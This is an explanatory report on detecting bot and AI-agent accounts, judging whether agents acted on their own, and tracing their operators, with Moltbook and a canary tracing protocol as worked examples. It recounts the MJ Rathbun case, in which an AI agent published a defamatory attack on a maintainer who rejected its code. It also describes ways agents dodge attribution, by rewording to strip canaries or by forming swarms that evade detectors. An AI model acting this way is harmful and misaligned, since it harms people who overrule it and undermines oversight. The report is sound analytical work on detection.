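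Researchers had this problem before they lost access. In *Study finds bot detection software isn't as accurate as it seems*, Walsh quotes Schutzman complaining that researchers train election bot detectors on "data gathered 10 years prior". Schutzman and his colleagues want platforms to share what they know or suspect about bots. Without that help, an outsider can still label a small set of current accounts by hand, but will struggle to label enough of them to measure a low false positive rate.

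### When the bot is a person

Wrongly labelling a named account as a bot can do more harm than a false positive in a website's log, which may only mean that someone has to solve an extra CAPTCHA. The label publicly presents a real person's opinions as fake, and other users may block the person or dismiss what they say. Some tools make blocking easier. Hays and colleagues mention a browser extension for blocking accounts that a classifier has labelled as bots.

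Katyal cites evidence that labelling errors can particularly affect people who don't write in English or who use minority dialects, and Botometer did worse on German accounts. These errors can also distort research conclusions, because a study that removes supposed bots before measuring public opinion may remove real people from one language group or one side of an argument.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser ask researchers to share the IDs of accounts they label as bots, because nobody can check the labels without them. But a public list could harm people whose accounts were wrongly labelled. Researchers could give the IDs to reviewers and to others who agree not to publish them, and release only totals to the public.

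### Checks before publishing a label

A researcher should be able to answer yes to each of these questions before publishing a count of bots or naming an account.

1. Does the report define "bot"? It should say whether the evidence shows scheduled posting, text from a language model, or a model that chooses the account's actions. Accounts that mix human and automated activity need their own category.

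2. Have people checked accounts from the same population? At least two people should label a random sample without seeing the detector's scores, and the report should give their rate of agreement, corrected for chance. The sample should include accounts that the detector did not flag, so that it also reveals missed bots. If the population contains several languages or topics, each needs its own sample.

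3. Is the sample large enough? If 90 of 100 randomly chosen flagged accounts turn out to be bots, the precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

4. Does the detector beat simple rules? The researcher should try one-question rules, such as account age or a single word, on the training data. If one of them does nearly as well, the researcher should find out how the accounts were collected.

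5. Does it work on a different botnet, and on people from a different source? A random split of one dataset can't answer this.

6. Is the precision acceptable at a realistic base rate? The report should state the cut-off, the recall and the false positive rate, and show how precision changes if bots are rarer than expected.

7. Does the label last? The researcher should score the accounts on several days, report how many change sides, and keep a copy of the data behind each score.

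8. For a named account, is there evidence besides the score? An owner's statement that the account is automated is strong evidence. A refusal message is weaker, since most people who posted one in 2023 were sharing a chatbot's output. The researcher should also contact the owner and allow time for a reply. If doubt remains, the account can stay in the total, with its uncertainty, but its name should stay out of the report.

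## Judging whether an agent acted on its own

Once observers know that an account belongs to an AI agent, they often want to know whether a person told the agent to do what it did. An agent could publish the same insult because it chose to after reading someone's reply or because its operator typed "insult him".

Operators also direct their agents to different degrees. An operator can dictate a post, ask for one on a given topic, approve a draft, or write general instructions weeks earlier that make a certain kind of post likely. In this section, an agent acts on its own if nobody ordered or approved the particular action, even if people wrote its general instructions.

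### Moltbook and the OpenClaw heartbeat

Much of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. People can read it, but they are meant to take part only through agents they set up. But anyone with an agent's access key can post as that agent, and for a time an exposed database let outsiders post as any agent.

Many of the agents on Moltbook use the OpenClaw harness, which stores all its data on the user's computer, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). An outside observer can therefore read an agent's posts but not its operator's messages.

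OpenClaw can start work without receiving a message. A scheduler called the heartbeat wakes the agent at set intervals, and the agent works through a checklist in HEARTBEAT.md. Each time, it also loads SOUL.md, which describes its personality (Lewis, 2026, *Autoreflection*). Both the operator and the agent can edit these files.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe how this worked on Moltbook:

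1. The operator installs Moltbook's "skill", a file of instructions for using the forum.
2. The skill tells the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat checklist.
3. When enough time has passed since its last visit, the agent downloads a further checklist from Moltbook's server. The interval was four hours at first and 30 minutes from 5 February.
4. The agent reads the feed, may post or comment, and waits for the next heartbeat.

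The operator can also message the agent at any time, and the agent can act immediately. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) calls the arrangement "delegated agency" because people write the instructions and software carries them out. Those people include Moltbook's staff, who write the checklist that agents download.

### Measuring how regularly an agent posts

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the heartbeat to estimate how many agents had human help. An agent on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, Li reasoned, while a person who prompts an agent will do so at odd times. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

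coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap.

Gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours have a mean of 4 hours and a standard deviation of 0.8 hours, so their coefficient of variation is 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours have the same mean but a standard deviation of 4.2 hours, so theirs is 1.06.

Li collected 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks and calculated the coefficient for every author with at least five posts:

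| Coefficient | Li's category | Authors | Share | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3–0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5–1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| 1.0–2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 authors who had posted often enough to be classified were autonomous and 54.8% were human-influenced. The other 46,094 authors, or 82% of the total, had posted too rarely.

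### Automatic agents that fail the test

The coefficient measures regularity, and an automatic agent can easily post irregularly. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and publishes three posts at once, with no human involvement. The gaps between its posts repeat as 0, 0 and 4 hours. The mean is 1.33 hours, the standard deviation is 1.89 and the coefficient is 1.41, so Li's method labels the agent human-influenced.

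Li removed gaps of less than one second to exclude duplicate posts. If all three posts went out within the same second, only the four-hour gaps would remain and the agent would look perfectly regular. If they went out five seconds apart, the short gaps would stay in and the coefficient would still be about 1.41. A delay of a few seconds would therefore change the label.

Other simple patterns also cause trouble:

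| Behaviour | Coefficient | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent posts every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| Agent wakes every four hours and posts half the time, at random | 0.71 | Unclear |
| Agent posts every four hours for two days, then every 30 minutes for five | 1.12 | Human-influenced |
| Agent publishes three posts, seconds apart, every four hours | 1.41 | Human-influenced |
| Operator dictates every post and schedules one every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |

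An agent that chooses at random whether to post has a coefficient of √(1 − p), where p is its chance of posting at each heartbeat. It counts as autonomous only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats. The third row simulates Moltbook's change from a four-hour to a 30-minute interval during the two weeks Li studied.

Li acknowledges that irregular posting could have other causes, such as technical problems with the computer that hosts an agent, or a personality file that makes its activity vary. The last row of the table shows that even a perfectly regular account may be following orders.

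### The shutdown as a test

Li had no accounts for which the right answer was known. Two other possible signs of human influence, promotional wording and the type of X account that owned the agent, showed no significant association with the timing categories. Neither sign therefore supports the timing method, though they may measure different kinds of influence, as Li suggests.

Li's main test of the method used a shutdown of Moltbook, which went offline after its exposed database was discovered. When the site returned, every agent needed a new access token. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and takes this as confirmation that the method separates human-operated agents from autonomous ones.

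The paper gives the overall share of irregular authors as 36.9% in one place and 54.8% in another. Using the 54.8% figure would shrink the difference from 51 percentage points to 33. The 36.9% may be left over from an earlier version of the analysis, which covered only ten days.

Li also reports that 47.9% of authors were autonomous between 3 and 6 February, just after the restart. This figure and the 87.7% could both be true, since the 87.7% covers only six hours, but Li's explanations for them contradict each other. Li attributes the 87.7% to human-operated agents returning first, and the 47.9% to heartbeat agents resuming before human operators did.

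Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li gives it as 44 hours, but the stated times, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. Moltbook can't have been completely offline for that whole period, because the data include comments from 2 February and *Form Without Function* reports a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February.

More seriously, the shutdown itself can make a regular agent look irregular. Suppose an agent publishes 15 posts at four-hour intervals, stops for 68 hours and then publishes 15 more at the same intervals. Its coefficient is 1.88, or 1.36 if the shutdown lasted 44 hours. Li describes removing only gaps under one second, so agents that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it would tend to fall into the human-influenced group, however they operated. This could account for much of the 87.7%.

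A reset that requires human help is also a poor test of autonomy. Every operator had to reconnect their agent, whether they dictated its posts or never looked at them. An agent's return time shows how soon its operator noticed the problem. Attentive operators may well prompt their agents more often, but they can also run fully automatic agents.

A researcher could test the method directly by running two groups of agents on the forum. One group would post only when the heartbeat triggered it, and people would prompt the other at times they chose. The coefficient is useful only if it distinguishes the two groups. Li recommends controlled experiments of this kind.

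### Who started the viral posts?

Li's most widely noticed conclusion was that people were behind the posts that made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness, manifestos against humanity and "Crustafarianism", a religion based on crustaceans. Li looked for the first author to mention each of six such themes. Of the four who had posted enough to classify, three were irregular and one was mixed.

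None of the four authors was autonomous by Li's measure, but this is weak evidence. Only 15.3% of the classified authors were autonomous, so four chosen at random would include none about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). Li attributed the manifestos to people, although their author's timing was mixed, because manifestos became seven times rarer after the restart. That drop may not show human authorship, since the phrase "my human" also became almost four times rarer, and Li attributes that phrase to suggestions in Moltbook's instructions.

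A keyword search picked out the first post on consciousness, which was an odd match because it discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Later authors could have started writing about consciousness without reading that post.

People may still have started many of the viral posts. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several famous screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on Moltbook. Checking cases one at a time takes longer but gives much better evidence about each.

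### Irregular accounts that no person could operate

*Form Without Function* uses the same statistic and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Zerhoudi and colleagues took the 100 most active accounts among those still active at the end of a 40-day period. Ninety-nine were irregular, with coefficients well above the study's cut-off of 0.7. Their median gaps between actions were under four minutes, and many were under one minute. The busiest account took 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The researchers conclude that these accounts were automated, because a person could not act so fast.

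Li measured only the gaps between posts, because agents often comment in response to others, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues chose their accounts by posts and comments together. An account could post on a strict schedule and still comment in bursts. The 100 busiest accounts are also unlikely to be typical of more than 120,000. Even so, the result is a clear reason not to treat irregular timing as a sign of a person.

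Fast bursts of activity don't show that a language model chose each action. A gap of 0.012 seconds between actions looks more like a script sending a prepared batch, and a person may have started the script. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns on Moltbook, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute, and attributes them to people using programs to post through agents' accounts.

### Why one post can't reveal a hidden instruction

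If timing doesn't work, an observer might hope to find better clues in the post itself. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, argue that no amount of public information about a single post can settle the question. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take any post that an agent wrote on its own, together with everything an observer can see: the text, time, community, votes and replies.
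2. An operator could have told the agent privately to write about that topic, in that style, at around that time.
3. The result could look exactly the same, so the public evidence fits both explanations.

The researchers call this a conjecture and say that the post's origin is "not identifiable". The argument shows that both explanations are possible, which is a convincing reason never to be certain, but one may still be much more likely than the other. If operators often order advertisements and agents rarely write them unprompted, an advertisement was probably ordered. Estimating those rates would require a large set of posts with known origins, which nobody has.

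*Behind the Prompt* allows one exception, for very fast reactions to unexpected events. Suppose an earthquake strikes at 14:00:00 and an agent posts a detailed comment about it 20 seconds later. Its operator would hardly have had time to hear the news, write an instruction and send it, so the agent probably acted without one. If the comment appears three hours later, an observer can't use the timing to judge whether the operator prompted it, because an agent acting on its own can also be slow.

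A fast reaction is good evidence that nobody ordered that particular comment after the event, but it doesn't rule out a standing instruction. An operator could have written "blame the government for every earthquake" a month earlier. The same limit applies to the three Moltbook agents whose machine signatures, Lewis argues, rule out human puppeteering. Timing can show that no person typed the posts, but not what the operator had written in SOUL.md.

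*Form Without Function* reports that 52% of the Moltbook posts that received comments got the first one within a minute. People probably did not order most of these comments one by one, though some may have come from simple scripts set up to reply to everything.

### What groups of agents can show

Patterns across many agents can still be informative. *Behind the Prompt* ranked almost 47,000 Moltbook agents by five signals, such as whether they had a verified email address and a confirmed owner, then compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. The top group was less likely to post only once, posted in a wider range of communities and varied its writing style more.

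These differences are real, but they don't show which group received more orders. The top group also posted less regularly, or "more spontaneously" in the researchers' words. Li would have counted the same irregularity as a sign of human influence. Without examples of known origin, the data can't show which interpretation is right.

Changes to public instructions offer a better test, because the observer knows what the agents received and when. *Form Without Function* draws on 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and compares activity before and after six changes. Around 1 March, a new version told agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. The new version also told agents to prioritize replies to their own posts, but the share of threads in which the original author took part barely changed, from 13.1% to 12.7%.

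A before-and-after comparison can mislead if something else changes at the same time. On 14 February, Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion in its largest community, and the number of posts about cryptocurrency there fell by 83%. But their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. The community's total number of posts must have fallen by about 80%, so the ban explains little of the decline in cryptocurrency posts. The March figures have a similar weakness, since they cover only a few days after the change and include no comparison group.

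This kind of study can show that many agents follow a checklist and which parts they follow. It can't detect private orders from operators or explain why a particular agent wrote a particular post.

### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, this dispute arose over a single post. The GitHub account crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) notes that the proposal was clearly AI-generated and that the profile displayed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, a common theme among OpenClaw agents.

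Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed the proposal. He explains in his series of posts *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project required a human to be involved in new code, and that he had written up this task for beginners to learn on. The account replied with a link to an article on its own blog that attacked him by name.

The article was about 1,100 words long. It accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and said he had decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces the passage. The account later published an apology but left its article up.

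#### The 59-hour record

Nobody claimed the agent at first, so Shambaugh asked for help analysing its public activity. A reader, Robert Lehmann, sent him a spreadsheet showing how to do it, and Shambaugh used the method to collect a fuller record from GitHub. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The article appeared 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch.

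Shambaugh called the record good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. It is at least strong evidence that software was operating the account, since one person could hardly have kept up that pattern by hand. He also analysed the account's activity by time of day, but found the results mostly reflected when people in the United States were replying to it.

A 59-hour record of continuous operation doesn't show who chose the target, because an agent under orders and an agent that made its own choice are about equally likely to produce one. An operator could have sent "write a post about this guy" in a few seconds without leaving a mark on GitHub, and the agent would have kept working through the night as before. Shambaugh wrote in the same post that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the article.

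#### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". In a statement Shambaugh published, the operator described running OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine and switching between models from several providers so that no single provider saw everything. The agent set its own scheduled reminders to look for projects, submit code and answer comments. The operator's messages to it were usually short, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

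The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared. The operator also said that when the agent reported the negative reaction, their only reply was "you should act more professional". One line of the statement seems to be missing the word "not", judging by the sentences around it. Read literally, it means that the operator did tell the agent what to say. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator's apology began with "if" and that the operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the article appeared.

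The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" when it was right. It contained no order to attack anyone, and it included the line "Don't be an asshole." The operator did not know when the line about standing down was added. A person may have written it, or the agent may have, since the file invited the agent to update it.

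#### Weighing the explanations

After reading the statement, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the article without an order or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat. He listed the evidence for each possibility, and much of it bears on only one of two questions:

| Evidence | Was software operating the account? | Did someone order the article? |
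|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of activity | Strong evidence that it was | Almost no evidence |
| Two posts of about 1,000 words in quick succession, with invented facts | Strong evidence that it was | Almost no evidence |
| Combative lines in SOUL.md | Little evidence | Some evidence against an order, if the file is genuine |
| An apology and no further attacks | Little evidence | Some evidence against deliberate trolling |
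| Six days of silence, then an anonymous statement | Little evidence | Some evidence that the operator approved |
| The operator's denial | Little evidence | Weak evidence against an order, because nobody can check it |

The strong evidence is all in the first column, and it justifies the low odds that a person wrote the article. Only the weaker evidence in the second column bears on which of the other two explanations gets 75% and which gets 20%. Shambaugh's preference for the first explanation is reasonable, though someone who distrusted the operator more could fairly reverse the two numbers.

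Shambaugh based part of his case for a human author on Li's study, which he summarised as finding that 54% of Moltbook activity came from "humans masquerading as bots". Li's figure is a share of classified accounts, not of activity, and it includes real agents that people had prompted, so it can't be used to measure human impostors.

The agent's own account is not much help. In a comment on GitHub, it said its operator had told it to stop wasting tokens on arguments, but only after the matplotlib incident. In the same discussion, it said it had deployed itself and given itself this advice. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and gave it little weight.

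Two records could have come close to settling whether the agent acted on its own. OpenClaw's conversation log would show any message from the operator before the article appeared, and an edit history of SOUL.md would show who wrote its combative lines. Both would have been on the operator's machine, and the operator could have altered them before publishing. An observer with only the GitHub record could report that software ran the account continuously for 59 hours and published the article during that time, but could not tell whether anyone had told it to.

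## Linking accounts and tracing them to an operator

MJ Rathbun's operator came forward, but most operators never do. To find one, an observer usually has to work out which accounts, posts and websites belong together before looking for a name, because a clue about one account applies to the others only if the same operator controls them.

### Building a network of accounts

Accounts that secretly work together have good reason not to follow one another, so follower lists can miss them. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes a common alternative, which connects each account to its actions, such as sharing a particular link, and then connects accounts that took the same actions. Near-identical sentences, close posting times and websites on the same server can also connect accounts.

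Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, built such networks from reposts, hashtags and links on Twitter. Their method works as follows:

1. Count how often each account used each item.
2. Give rare items more weight. The weight is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a link that 10 of them shared has a weight of 4.6, and a hashtag that 500 of them used has a weight of 1.1.
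3. Compare the weighted counts of two accounts. Their similarity runs from 0, for no items in common, to 1, for the same items in the same proportions.
4. Deal the items out again at random, keeping each account as active and each item about as popular as before, and recalculate the similarity. Repeat this 100,000 times.
5. Calculate the p-value, which is roughly the share of random results at least as high as the real one.

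Without the last two steps, the similarity can be misleading. In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair, because accounts that use hundreds of popular hashtags inevitably share many of them. The high p-value means that the second pair's hashtags are no evidence of a connection, though the accounts could still be connected.

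Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of the method on nine operations that platforms had identified. The best version averaged an AUROC of about 0.75, but the results ranged from almost perfect for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where it tended to rank ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the operation's. They also left out accounts with too little activity to compare, which removed about half of the operations' accounts.

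### Two accounts that post seconds apart

Timing evidence also needs a baseline. Suppose accounts A and B reply to the same 40 posts by a politician, and their replies to eight of them are less than ten seconds apart.

If each account replied at a random moment in the 12 hours after a post appeared, the chance of such a short gap would be about 0.05% per post. An observer would expect 0.02 cases in 40 posts, so eight would be very strong evidence that the accounts are connected.

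But A and B could be two fans who get notifications and always reply within two minutes. The chance of a gap under ten seconds between their replies is then 1 − (110/120)² = 16%, and an observer would expect about six such gaps. Two fans acting independently would produce eight or more about 30% of the time.

To tell these explanations apart, the observer can measure how quickly the politician's other followers reply and look at posts that nobody was rushing to answer. If A and B reply seconds apart to an obscure post from three weeks ago, a notification can't explain the timing. News events cause the same problem as notifications, since thousands of people may share one article within minutes of its publication.

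Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, measured how much the choice of baseline matters, using 26 known influence operations. Their simplest baseline scatters all actions evenly over the period of the data. Another draws the times from everyone who acted on the same item, so a rush to share a viral post counts as normal. Treating each type of action in each operation as a separate case, they predicted that the coordinated group should be easy to detect in 84% of cases with the simplest baseline and 36% with the one that allows for viral posts.

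The stricter baseline can hide real coordination. If only two accounts in the data shared a link, the baseline is drawn only from their own two timestamps, so a gap of three seconds looks normal.

An algorithm that searches for the most closely connected group of accounts will always return one, so finding a tight cluster is not evidence of coordination either. With the simplest baseline, the theory predicted that detection was impossible in six cases. The algorithms found a significantly dense cluster in all six, but none matched the operation better than a random selection of accounts. When Iannucci and colleagues combined all types of action, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts in a cluster belonged to the operation, depending on the baseline.

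Results were better for some single types of action. The highest median F1 was 0.62, for accounts that reposted the same posts. But the researchers had told the algorithm how many accounts to look for, which a real observer wouldn't know. They also suspect that the known operations are unusually easy to find, since platforms may have missed those that hid better.

An observer should therefore read what the accounts in a cluster posted and run the same analysis on ordinary accounts interested in the same topic. Iannucci and colleagues cite work by Pantè and colleagues in which apparent coordination between different states' operations was no longer statistically supported after a comparison with ordinary accounts.

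### Shared software defaults

Unrelated AI agents can look linked because thousands of them may run the same harness, wake at the same default interval and follow the same downloaded checklist. On Moltbook, Li found "my human" and similar phrases, which the forum's instructions had suggested, in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown. An observer who linked accounts by shared phrases would have put a large part of the forum in one cluster. To avoid such errors, an observer can install the harness, run it with its default settings, and discard any link that those settings produce.

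Names can mislead in the same way. Li removed numbers and common endings such as "bot" from agents' names and found 1,448 groups of at least three agents with the same base name. These groups contained 6,823 of the 22,020 agents examined. The 167 agents in the "coalition_node" group probably had one operator or a common plan, since few people would choose that name independently. The 125 in the "Gpt" group could easily have had dozens of operators.

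### The Moltbook comment farm

Li's strongest case of coordination involves four accounts named EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. Together they posted 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of the 405,707 that Li had collected up to 5 February. This is about 3% of all comments on Moltbook over fourteen days, which Li puts at 3.86 million.

Software must have posted these comments. Of the 118,455 with a usable timestamp, 99.8% appeared on 5 February, an average of more than one a second.

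The phrase "sub-second coordination" in Li's summary conflates two measurements. The sub-second figure is the typical gap between consecutive comments, apparently from the same account. Only gaps between different accounts are relevant to whether the accounts worked together. On the 877 posts where at least two of the accounts commented, the median gap between different accounts was 12 seconds, and about three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute.

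Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts, after comparing the gaps between their comments with what random arrivals would produce. The accounts commented an average of 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters, and almost always on posts with few upvotes. Unrelated scripts that watched for new posts would also comment close together, so ruling out random arrivals doesn't show that the accounts shared an operator.

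The wording of the comments doesn't establish whether one operator ran all four accounts. Li found that each account's comments varied more than a typical agent's and counts this as evidence against a single operator. But two comments from different accounts were about as similar as two from the same account (0.160 and 0.157), as you might expect if one program wrote for all four. The comments could also have varied because they replied to posts on many topics.

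The burst of activity on a single day is better evidence of a common plan, although another account, ClaudeOpenBot, also posted 8,337 comments that day. One operator probably ran the four accounts, but the evidence doesn't rule out two or three people with similar scripts.

Li reports that the accounts' share of comments then fell from 32.1% to 0.5%. Part of this drop may come from a change in sampling. Li collected every available comment up to 5 February but afterwards favoured heavily discussed posts, while the four accounts tended to comment on posts with few upvotes.

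### When the text no longer matches

Language models have made it easy to write a thousand different posts, which weakens methods that link accounts by copied text. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), later published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues forecast groups of AI agents that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different words, and adapt to people's reactions with little supervision. They expect the agents' varied slang and irregular posting times to defeat detectors that look for copied text and synchronized posting.

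There is little sign of such swarms so far. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence in October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. They distinguish four levels of capability:

- People use AI to write or translate posts.
- People direct a set of AI personas.
- Agents adapt a campaign with less supervision.
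- Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

Schroeder and colleagues expect operations that combine people and AI to come before autonomous ones. They cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles when it adopted AI, with no detectable loss of credibility. Schroeder led both papers and had good reason to report a working swarm, so probably none had come to light by then. This is weaker evidence that none existed, because swarms were predicted to be hard to detect.

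Some ties between accounts are harder to disguise than wording. Fox8's bots kept linking to the same three websites because the operator wanted people to visit them. A campaign also needs accounts, servers and money, and changing the text does not hide those.

### From a cluster to an operator

To put a name to a cluster, an observer looks for things that the operator had to register, rent or pay for:

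| Trace | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | The date, the registrar and sometimes the owner's name or email address | Privacy services often hide the owner, and people can enter false details |
| Website certificates | Other domains on the same certificate, which public logs list | A hosting company may put unrelated customers on one certificate |
| Hosting | Websites that share a server | Thousands of customers can share one cloud address |
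| Reused handles | The same unusual username on another service | Anyone can register somebody else's username |
| Leaked keys | Two projects that use the same secret key | Someone may have stolen the key or copied it with the code |
| Payments | Transfers between cryptocurrency addresses on a public ledger | An address has no name until an exchange or a customer supplies one |
| Working hours | When a person changes settings or repairs a fault | The times may reflect the agent's schedule instead |

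Archived copies can be more useful than current records, because an operator may have hidden a name or deleted a key only after the project attracted attention. Trying out a leaked key could be illegal. An observer who finds one should instead report it to the provider, which can look up the account.

Working hours are particularly unreliable evidence when an agent runs day and night. The useful timestamps come from actions a person probably took, such as creating accounts or reconnecting them after a shutdown. Even a clear pattern only suggests a time zone, which may be that of the people replying to the agent rather than the operator, as it was with MJ Rathbun.

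Some platforms publish a link from an agent to its owner, but the link may lead only to another account. Li found 18,651 X accounts listed as owners of Moltbook agents, and 31% of them had no followers. Li calls these "burner" accounts, though some may have belonged to people who had just joined X to register an agent.

### How much confidence the evidence supports

A report should state which of these claims it is making:

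| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same software | Matching signs of a harness, such as its default wording or typing behaviour |
| 2 | Coordinated accounts | At least two kinds of tie that chance, popular topics and software defaults don't explain |
| 3 | Same operator | Something that only one party should control, such as a private key or an unshared server, and a second independent trace |
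| 4 | Named account or organisation | A reliable record that connects the operator's key, server or payments to that name |
| 5 | This named person | Independent records, such as logins and payments, that show the person was in control at the time, or an admission with proof that only the operator could supply |

Suppose six accounts recommend the same investment website in different words. All six post at half past the hour, but this supports only level 1 because every agent with that harness's default settings does the same. Five also link to several new pages on the website before anyone else has mentioned those pages. Together with their shared choice of topics, this supports level 2.

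The website's certificate also covers an online shop, and both sites list the same cryptocurrency address for payment. One operator probably runs both sites. This link is level 3 for the sites but not for the six accounts, because the operator may have paid someone else to promote the sites. The shop's contact page names a company, and the company register lists a director. The observer can report that the website appears to be connected to the company, but there is no evidence yet that the director set up the agents or knew about them.

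An anonymous admission, such as the one from MJ Rathbun's operator, doesn't reach level 5 either.

#### Planted clues

Operators can plant false traces. They can register a domain in a rival's name, set a server to another country's time zone or write comments in another language. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained a record of the tools used to build it, but that record had been copied from the software of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. The security company Kaspersky spotted the forgery because the program could not have been built with tools as old as those listed in the record. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

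One way to weigh a clue is by how hard it is to fake. Anyone can type a name into a registration form, and a language model can easily produce a convincing backstory in fluent Russian. A payment from a company's bank account is much harder to fake. Several easily faked clues that point to the same person don't add up to strong evidence, because one operator could have planted them all in an afternoon.

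An account's activity may also come from someone other than its owner. For example, a Moltbook post made while the database was exposed is weak evidence about the agent's registered owner.

The methods for finding a malicious operator can also expose someone who uses a pseudonym for safety. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists tools that automatically connect a person's accounts across services as a privacy risk. Observers can often give a suspected name privately to the platform or the provider, which can check it against records that outsiders don't have.

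### The gap between victim and provider

A person who receives threats from an agent can see its messages and when they arrived. The model provider's records show which customer account paid for the model calls. But the victim doesn't know which provider to ask, and the provider can't see what the agent did with the model's replies. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap. It also appeared in the Hugging Face intrusion, where the victim and the provider investigated separately at first.

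Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that investigators can already trace an operator through legal requests and company records, but each case needs its own slow investigation. They propose placing a distinctive mark, called a canary, in something the agent will read, and then having providers search their logs for it.

Suppose an agent is running a romance scam by text message, and the police have taken over the victim's side of the conversation. The protocol has four steps:

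1. The police put the canary in their messages. If the operator isn't trying to hide, a made-up reference number is enough. If the operator may be rewording messages before the model sees them, the police instead choose five features at random from a list of 30, such as an angry tone or a particular habit of speech, and write messages that contain them. The list can be public, but the choice of five stays secret.
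2. The police record when the agent received the messages. They send the canary and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window. It looks for the exact reference number, or uses a classifier to find sessions with, say, at least three of the five features.
4. The provider ranks the matching sessions and reviews the accounts behind them. It can warn or suspend a customer, or give the customer's details to the police through the proper legal process.

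The police need several features because a single one, such as talking to somebody angry, will fit many customers' agents at any given moment. If the police can't contact the agent, they can put canaries on web pages or in files that it is likely to open, and record when it opens them.

#### How well it worked

In the tests without filtering, every exact code placed in conversations and server responses could be recovered. Ordinary software can lose a code, for example by summarising a web page before the model reads it, and an operator can deliberately remove codes by paraphrasing everything.

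Combinations of features survived general rewording much better. "Targeted rewriting" in this table means that the operator knew the full list of features and changed every one it found:

| Type of agent | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions found | After general rewording | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web scraper | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
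| Chat agent | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking agent | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Web pages probably resisted targeted rewriting because they repeat the same features in headings, menus and text. Targeted rewriting defeated the method for chat agents at this setting, but it also damaged their messages. In a separate test with nine features, it doubled the messages' length and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers. In another test, it cut the hacking agent's success rate on challenges from 39% to 17%.

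An operator could instead drop every conversation that might contain a canary. At one strict setting, the operator would abandon 84% of ordinary conversations. A scammer might accept that loss if new victims were easy to find.

If a provider had 100,000 other conversations in the time window, an error rate of 1.5% would produce 1,500 false matches alongside the scammer's session. Running the test three times, with new features each time, would help. If the errors were independent and the same accounts were active each time, on average fewer than one unrelated account would match in all three tests, while the scammer's account would do so about 90% of the time. In practice, some customers' conversations will keep matching falsely because the people in them always write in the same style.

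Chocron and colleagues got all these figures from synthetic conversations, saved web pages and fifteen hacking challenges they had built themselves, not from a provider's real logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the features easier to find.

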